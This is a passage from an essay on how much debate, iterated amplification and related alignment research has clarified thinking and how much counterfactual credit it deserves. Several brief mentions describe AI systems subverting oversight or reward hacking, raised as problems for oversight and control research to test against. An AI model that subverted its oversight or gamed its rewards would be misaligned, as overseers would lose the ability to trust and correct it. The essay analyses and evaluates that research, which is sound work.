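3. The clarity changed what other people did.
4. The change was worth more than the best other use of the same effort.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that new concepts drive scientific progress. If he is right, research that produces new concepts can be very valuable even if it is never deployed. But most new concepts don't lead to progress, so we can't tell from his general claim whether the ones from debate and iterated amplification did.

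The work on latent knowledge gives the best example of a confusion that mattered. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that it will learn to say what it knows, because the human simulator in the vault example would earn the same rewards. It's natural to assume otherwise, and somebody who hasn't noticed the problem can propose "training the model to be honest" without saying how the training would do it, which is fairly close to nonsense in Soares's sense.

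The deconfusion argument does not apply to research on critics that find bugs, because nobody was confused about whether a list of likely bugs might help a reviewer. McAleese and colleagues provided a useful measurement that people lacked, but it has to be justified on other grounds.

Debate research left people less confused about the subject. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie, which didn't distinguish doubting a lie from being able to say what is wrong with it. By 2020 Barnes and Christiano had listed the conditions under which an honest debater gets stuck, and by 2026 the theory included a number, ρ, that measures how fragile an argument is. Disagreements also became easier to pin down. In 2025 Barnes and Pfau needed only a few comments to identify Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate. People who are badly confused about a subject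 usually can't work out what they disagree about that quickly.

Debate research may have added some confusion about what debate would achieve if it worked. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls the step from debate to truthfulness, and from there to solved alignment, a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and then going back to a much bolder one. This is easy to do here because a judge who picks the right answer more often is a long way from a superintelligence that does what people want.

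There is strong evidence that earlier alignment ideas, especially the 2018 debate paper, influenced Anthropic's debate research. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman said his team's work grew out of those ideas and owed them "a big debt". But the team took over a method as well as a way of thinking, so it's hard to say how much the clearer thinking contributed. Bowman also warned that people who talk about debate in AI safety may mean various things other than what his team was doing, which suggests that the term is still not very clear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used factored cognition to study whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning. Their work is better evidence that the clearer thinking helped, because they kept the idea and dropped its original purpose.

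The obfuscated arguments problem is surprisingly weak evidence for this premise, given how well it supported the previous one. The post describing the problem had been public for more than four years when Irving wrote that too little empirical work had dealt with its details. Researchers could understand and cite the post, then run an experiment in which the problem could not appear.

The physics debates seem to have been well worth the effort. They needed a small team, some paid judges and no large models, and in 2026 Irving still used their main finding as his first example of an obstacle that labs should worry about.

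Iterated amplification is harder to defend in this way, because Christiano's time was valuable. Patel credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which went into general use. Leike and Carlsmith could probably have planned to automate alignment research without amplification. So if amplification's main product was a clearer picture of bootstrapping, Christiano might have done more good by spending those months on something else. We can't be sure, because nobody knows what else he would have worked on.

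### Christiano's estimate, and a narrower view

Christiano made a rough estimate in 2021, when someone asked which AI safety research had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe. He imagined that the labs training the largest models suddenly received far more computing power, enough to make their models dangerous, and asked which research would help them then. He thought the labs would want to train on human feedback, using the best evaluations they could find, and that the existing discussion of debate and amplification would probably have a "moderate positive impact" on their ability to use AI in those evaluations.

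He was crediting the discussion rather than a finished method, which is about as close as an estimate of practical benefit can get to crediting deconfusion. He thought familiarity with human feedback would probably help directly. He gave interpretability a modest chance of exposing a serious problem in a trained model in time for people to change course. He also thought that who worked on alignment teams and how the labs were governed would be quite important, though harder to trace to safety research.

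Christiano wasn't sure that his imagined scenario was a good way to set priorities, because most research helps indirectly, by speeding up later research. He was also judging ideas that were largely his own. Still, his assessment of "moderate" has held up reasonably well. If Irving is right that labs now train models against a model's critique, they are doing roughly what he had in mind, though there is no evidence that the discussion of debate helped them do it.

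Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would judge oversight research by more practical standards. He calls it a good direction and is reasonably optimistic that it can help people oversee AIs somewhat smarter than themselves. He is most excited about three sorts of work:

- making it difficult for an AI to subvert the oversight process, and testing this on the assumption that it is trying to
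- improving what AIs produce on conceptual questions where answers are very hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and some alignment research
- reliably detecting reward hacking by AIs capable enough that human overseers would often miss it

He doubts that debate or amplification will keep working on arbitrarily powerful models, and thinks researchers should aim at systems of roughly human ability or somewhat above. Another researcher replied that methods which draw on the model's own knowledge might work on much more powerful models, and that something like debate might too, but only with substantial new ideas.

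Each item on Greenblatt's list is meant to make some AI system safer or more useful, and he doesn't count understanding as a product in itself. Much of the theory of debate concerns debaters far more capable than the judge. If he is right about which systems research should target, that theory is worth less than the researchers who developed it think, even where it is perfectly clear.

### Resolution's bet on finding obstacles

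In 2026 a large funder funded work based on roughly the opposite view. Irving and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to found a nonprofit called Resolution (initially Sequent). It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Its founders think the labs' experiments are unlikely to give anyone good reason, before training a superintelligence, to expect things to go well. They plan a portfolio of theoretical and empirical projects, some meant to find working methods and others to show that alignment is difficult. Any of these projects could fail. One reason they gave for staying outside the labs is "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles, they expect it to be easier to say so loudly from outside.

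Irving explained to 80,000 Hours how an obstacle could help a lab. Resolution would describe a way for some part of the lab's training plan to fail, then show, by proof or small experiment, one algorithm that fails in this way and another that doesn't. The lab could try the second algorithm on its own systems. The algorithm would probably need a lot of tuning, but the lab would at least know which direction to go in. Irving says the space of possible algorithms is huge and labs do hardly any theory to narrow it down.

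Finding an obstacle could also help persuade people to slow down. Irving thinks the methods that work may turn out slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. Developers might accept an algorithm that made training two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but they are unlikely to do so in the middle of a race.

Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. According to the announcement, the aim is faster progress towards well-founded confidence in alignment, or else evidence of why alignment is hard.

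This is a much larger bet than deconfusion alone would justify, and the founders clearly hope for methods that work. Resolution's approach also differs from MIRI's in 2018, when MIRI had just decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly, after checking for results that could be misused. If the third premise matters, Resolution has the better policy, because a clearer understanding can't change what others do unless it is shared.

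Resolution also relies heavily on AI to speed up its research, which suits some parts of the work better than others. A program can check a proof, but deconfusion is supposed to produce good definitions, and the founders suggest that choosing these may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also say that today's models don't have the judgement of the best human researchers.

### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

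Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, debated Irving for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and each held his hand low or high to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of any that closely resemble them, and Irving held his hand high. They then discussed how Resolution is supposed to make a difference, and then scalable oversight in detail.

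Their disagreement affects how useful it is to find an obstacle. If Yudkowsky is right, a better understanding of obfuscated arguments won't enable any existing institution to align a superintelligence, and the main reason to demonstrate the problem is to convince people not to build a superintelligence. If Irving is right, the demonstration can also help researchers decide what to try next. Irving supports both aims, and when 80,000 Hours asked him when AI development should slow down, he said "Now" and guessed that fewer than ten people would have to agree for it to happen.

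### False confidence

Partial understanding can be worse than none if it makes people bolder. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, made this argument to Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, in a long exchange about debate. Collman guessed that debate research does more harm than good, though he said he might be wrong. His main worry was that intelligent, careful people, rather than reckless companies, might believe that a debate-like method works when it doesn't.

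Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and won't release it unless the figure is below 10%. Debate training reduces the real risk to 20%. But the developer understands the problems debate doesn't solve less well than the ones it does, so it now puts the risk at 8% and releases a model it would not have released without the research.

Shah replied that this argument proves too much, because most safety work in other fields made things safer even though it paid little attention to whether people would respond by taking more risks. Seat belts, he said, were a likely example. He also doubted that fear was holding anyone back. If all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow, he thought, companies would develop more capable systems at about the same speed. In the example, a developer who was going to release the model anyway has cut the risk from 30%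 to 20%, which is an improvement.

Collman answered that AI differs from cars because people can build an AI system without understanding it and may be unable to recover from a single failure, whereas car makers can learn from years of crashes whether they have misjudged a risk. He added that too much caution about one danger doesn't make up for missing another: "being over-cautious around fire doesn't stop us from drowning". He accepted that frightening research wouldn't restrain the most careless companies. But he thought humanity was doomed anyway if nothing constrained those companies, so he cared about the scenarios in which more careful people make the decisions.

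Shah's argument is stronger in general, but Collman has a point about AI. Their main disagreement is over whether debate research will lead anyone to go ahead who would otherwise hold back, and neither had evidence about that.

The objection is weaker against deconfusion than against debate as a method, because a clearly stated obstacle should make people more worried. Collman himself prefers research that shows how far people are from a solution. But he also warned that researchers can find a concrete problem, make it a target, and fix it without fixing its cause. Barnes found the title of the 2025 prover-estimator paper misleading, and it could also leave someone who read no further too confident. Irving has noticed the same temptation in plans to automate safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

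### Clarity that comes too late

Soares's own examples suggest another objection, which is that deconfusion may take too long. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects superintelligence in two to three years. Archimedes had some of the ideas of calculus about 1,900 years before anyone turned them into a method that others could learn, and Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

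More people may not help much if, as Soares thought, some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. MIRI's later history is also discouraging, because Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their own alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to be MIRI's main focus.

The usual reply is that clear ideas take a long time to produce but spread quickly. Soares says that in 1998 even serious thinkers talked nonsense about the risks of AI, and that 20 years later a 14-year-old could avoid their mistakes by reading one book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That is a fair point about ideas that already exist. A developer could read Barnes and Christiano's post today and stop treating a critic's silence as proof that an argument is sound. But the speed at which ideas spread doesn't help anyone who is waiting for a full theory of alignment, or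 even for a solution to the problem that post describes.

### What would count against the claim

The claim that research clarified something is easy to make and hard to refute. Part of the reason, as Soares noticed, is that the result of clearing up a confusion usually sounds obvious afterward, so a real advance and a restatement of common sense can look alike. People are also poor judges of their own clarity, since they may feel perfectly clear while confused.

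But researchers could test whether a particular idea, such as obfuscated arguments, has deconfused people. They could write 20 short safety plans, half of which wrongly assume that there is no flaw if no critic can find one, and give them to people who have read Barnes and Christiano's post and to similar people who haven't. If the readers missed the mistake just as often as the others, the post didn't deconfuse them. Researchers could also show people who use the term a set of failed debates and ask which ones it applies to. If their answers agreed no more than chance would predict, they would not share a concept. Both tests would take few resources, and there is no sign that anyone has run them.

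The experiments that followed the 2020 post were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, which already counts against the third premise. Resolution now has the money, people and motive to do better. If its debate experiments can't detect the problem either, it will be hard to maintain that understanding obfuscated arguments changed how people work. The first premise would be undermined if models eventually become able to sustain a debate for dozens of turns but never use such arguments, even when nothing else would win. That would suggest the problem Barnes and Christiano clearly described didn't matter much.

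## How much of the credit belongs to debate and amplification research

Research can clear up a confusion and still deserve little credit for it, if somebody else was about to do the same. Counterfactual credit is the part of a benefit that would not have come, or would have come later, without the work in question. For example, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, and (Roughly) Daily (2025), drawing on the writer Brian Potter, reports that he beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours. Bell has priority because he was first, and he has most of the influence because his company won the legal dispute that followed. But without his filing, the patent office would still have received an application for a telephone a few hours later, so his counterfactual credit for filing first is small.

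The documented links are evidence that debate and amplification research influenced later work, but they can't show what alignment researchers would have done without that research.

### Ideas in the air

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. Kelly (2010) quotes the paper's conclusion: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" On this view, once the parts exist and people want the result, somebody will put them together.

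In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person is known to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For instance, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

But Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that if very few people are working on a problem, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

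Lists of famous cases also make multiple discovery look more common than it is. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives figures that include ordinary work. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. If others have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an idea each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that none of them will have published it after 20 years.

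Important ideas attract more people. Clancy estimates that if an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, there is only a 12% chance that it will still be undiscovered after 20 years. The ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those whose importance is obvious only afterwards, because few people look for them.

Whether others would have found an idea anyway depends largely on how many people had both the means and a reason to find it. In 2022, every company with a language model had a reason to want cheap grading, and the model could write criticism. In 2020, only a handful of people were studying debate closely enough to come across obfuscated arguments. A small or isolated community can go a long time without an idea, as happened in mathematics during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help.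 He then learned from a Soviet mathematician that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

### Estimating the time gained

Suppose an idea will be useful for T years after its publication. Let p be the chance that somebody else would have reached it in that time, and d the delay if they did. The expected gain from the original research is

p × d + (1 − p) × T years.

With illustrative values of ten years for T, 80% for p and two years for d, the gain is 1.6 + 2, or 3.6 years. More than half of this comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would have found the idea. If the idea saves other researchers a combined ten years of work annually, the gain is worth 36 researcher-years.

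This assumes that people start using the idea immediately, which experimenters didn't do with obfuscated arguments. If nobody uses an idea until five years after its publication, a rival who published it two years later would have caused no delay. The gain then comes only from the 20% chance of having no rival, so it falls to 20% of five years, or one year.

| Chance that others reach the idea | Delay if they do | Gain if use starts at once | Gain if use starts after five years |
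|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 year | 1.45 years | 0.25 years |
| 80% | 2 years | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| 40% | 4 years | 7.6 years | 3 years |

If each year gained is worth ten researcher-years, the estimates range from 2.5 to 76 researcher-years. The original research would then have been worth between half and about 15 times the effort put into it, assuming it took five researcher-years. It's hard to rule out any of the rows, but Clancy's figure of 10% a year gives some guidance, since it implies about a 65% chance that others would reach an idea within ten years.

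The formula also assumes that the replacement would have been just as good, and it leaves out any harm the research did.

### Six ideas compared

The delays in this table are guesses about how much later alignment researchers would have had each idea in a usable form.

| Idea | Earliest clear statement | Independent route | Documented link | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level reward | Ought's case for process supervision, 2022, which grew out of factored cognition | Verifiers trained on final answers, which also rewarded lucky reasoning | OpenAI cited Uesato's 2022 paper, which Irving co-wrote | Under a year |
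| Model critics | The debate paper, 2018 | Demand for cheap grading; Constitutional AI | OpenAI's critic papers cite debate | Under a year |
| Obfuscated arguments | Barnes and Christiano, 2020, after a related problem in 2019 | Complexity theory; careful debates between people | Later debate protocols were designed to deal with it | Two to five years, or never |
| Legibility | Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Interactive proofs; the arrival of reasoning models | Anil's paper cites debate, but two main papers on monitoring reasoning don't cite Anil's | Up to a year |
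| Latent knowledge | Christiano, 2020, and the 2021 report | MIRI's ontology identification; probes, from 2016 | Christiano co-wrote the report, and later experiments cite it | One to four years for the problem, almost none for probes |
| Bootstrapping | I. J. Good, 1965 | Companies automating their own research | Leike thanked debate researchers; Clymer used the term "iterated amplification" | None for the plan, perhaps a year or two for its conditions |

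The obfuscated arguments problem is the strongest case for crediting this research, because few people were in a position to find it. Nobody seems to have published it independently, but this is weak evidence. As Clancy points out, people who could have made a discovery usually hear about it once it is public, so they can't make it independently.

However, debate researchers have used this idea most, and if nobody had worked on debate, nobody would have needed to know about a flaw in debate protocols. Irving predicts that the problem also threatens the methods companies use. If he turns out to be right, debate research deserves much more credit.

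The case for crediting debate and amplification research is also fairly strong for latent knowledge. MIRI studied part of the problem first, but people who had spent several years trying to design help for human judges would naturally ask whether the problem would remain even if that help were excellent. The case is much weaker for the experiments on probes, since the tools already existed.

Debate and amplification research has well-documented links to critics and step-level rewards, but it probably deserves little counterfactual credit for them. OpenAI published its first critics four years after the debate paper. Weak language models had probably been holding critics back, so having the idea in 2018 may not have brought them forward at all. Still, a small share of the credit for something widely used could be worth more than all the credit for something obscure. For example, if critics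 saved researchers a thousand years of work annually, having them even three months earlier would save 250 researcher-years.

The case for crediting this research with the work on legibility is also weak, because Anil and colleagues got most of what they needed from interactive proofs. Amplification research deserves some credit for spelling out the conditions under which the bootstrapping plan would work, but not for the plan itself.

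### Credit for people

The research may have had more influence through the later work of the people who did it. After her debate experiments at OpenAI, Barnes founded METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do and began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, went on to lead Redwood Research, which is known for work on controlling AI systems even if they are trying to cause harm. Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers and later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano had moved from running OpenAI's language model alignment team to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him.

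METR's evaluations and Redwood's work on control don't depend on debate or amplification working. If the earlier research helped these organisations, it was probably by giving their founders experience, reputations and colleagues, which a search for borrowed concepts would miss.

According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, hoping to start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which had to build a lot of infrastructure. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. Some of the team began using RLHF in OpenAI's products, and Leike took charge after Christiano left in 2021. So a team whose leader wanted to work on debate became the basis for much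 of OpenAI's later alignment research, passing on staff and code as well as ideas.

But Barnes and Shlegeris might well have worked on AI safety anyway. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks safety researchers at the labs pay too much attention to being the only person pursuing a particular agenda, and that if they left, others at the lab would probably do some of their work. If he is right, OpenAI might also have found other people to do some of what the debate team did.

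Christiano is harder to replace. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of "a considerable array of other scientists", who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. Christiano worked on amplification, debate, obfuscated arguments and latent knowledge, in a field with few other people who could have made the same discoveries. This is a reason to give him more credit, but also to give the debate and amplification projects less, because he might have had some of the same ideas while working on something else.

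The best evidence that the concepts themselves mattered would come from researchers who had read the papers but never worked with the people who wrote them. The MIT group that kept debate's model of human judgement but dropped the second debater may be an example, because it built on published theorems.

### Christiano's assessment of his own work

Christiano's 2023 post is a useful model for assessing credit because it covers possible harm as well as benefit. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the harder problems that amplification was supposed to solve. He worked on RLHF partly to change that.

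The main criticism of RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent then, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable". Much of this dispute turned out to be about what they were measuring. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and once this was clear, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase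 of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT's release would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka about 8 to 16.

In the same discussion, Christiano gave what he considered the most compelling argument that the work had achieved little: most of the methods meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for better models. He had expected debate and splitting up questions to start "working interestingly" with a smaller model in the GPT-3 family, and said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. This supports the less favorable column of the first table, where people can't use an idea for years after its publication.

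He defends his work on RLHF by saying that somebody was definitely going to develop it sooner or later. That reduces his share of any harm, but also of the benefit. He answers that developing it early let researchers start sooner on what came next. This answer depends on the next methods having succeeded, and by his own account they were slow to work.

By the same rule, if debate research gets credit for what its researchers did later, it also gets some of the blame. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first such model. DeepMind would presumably have built one anyway after GPT-3, but Ngo worries about this kind of excuse.

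### Ngo's warning

Ngo argues that alignment researchers at the leading companies justified advancing AI with claims about what would have happened otherwise. The past could have gone many ways without a given person's work, so anyone who wants to feel useful or keep a prestigious job can focus on the versions that make the work look good. One of his examples is the argument that faster progress now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. People defended speeding up whichever part of AI development they worked on, and assumed that something else would limit progress.

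Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF at all, but finds his arguments "very defensive". Christiano had written that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with ordinary training on good dialogues. Ngo replies that OpenAI found people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Barnes told Ngo that this result probably exaggerates the difference, because the small model was trained to please those particular raters.

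The warning applies to the calculation above. A debate researcher applying for a grant could choose 40% and four years, and a critic could choose 95% and one year, without either saying anything obviously false. Nobody should use such a figure to justify a decision they already wanted to make.

The comparison between ideas is more reliable than the figures. Even someone who thinks other researchers would have found everything quickly should expect critics to have come sooner than obfuscated arguments, because far more people had a reason to build critics. An estimate is also more trustworthy if the person making it has nothing to gain from it and states in advance what would change their mind. Ngo recommends that people name the beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when those beliefs prove wrong.

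Ngo can't avoid counterfactuals either. Saying that alignment researchers sped up AI implies that it would have developed more slowly without them. He also makes a reasonable argument about what would have happened anyway when he rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build huge language models. He argues that she doesn't take the steady improvement of computer chips seriously enough.

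We need such reasoning to credit people for withholding research, because the credit depends on what would have happened if they had published it. In a reply to his post, a researcher from a small group called ACS said that in early 2023 its members had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking. They decided not to publish or pursue these ideas, and continued their theoretical work. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.
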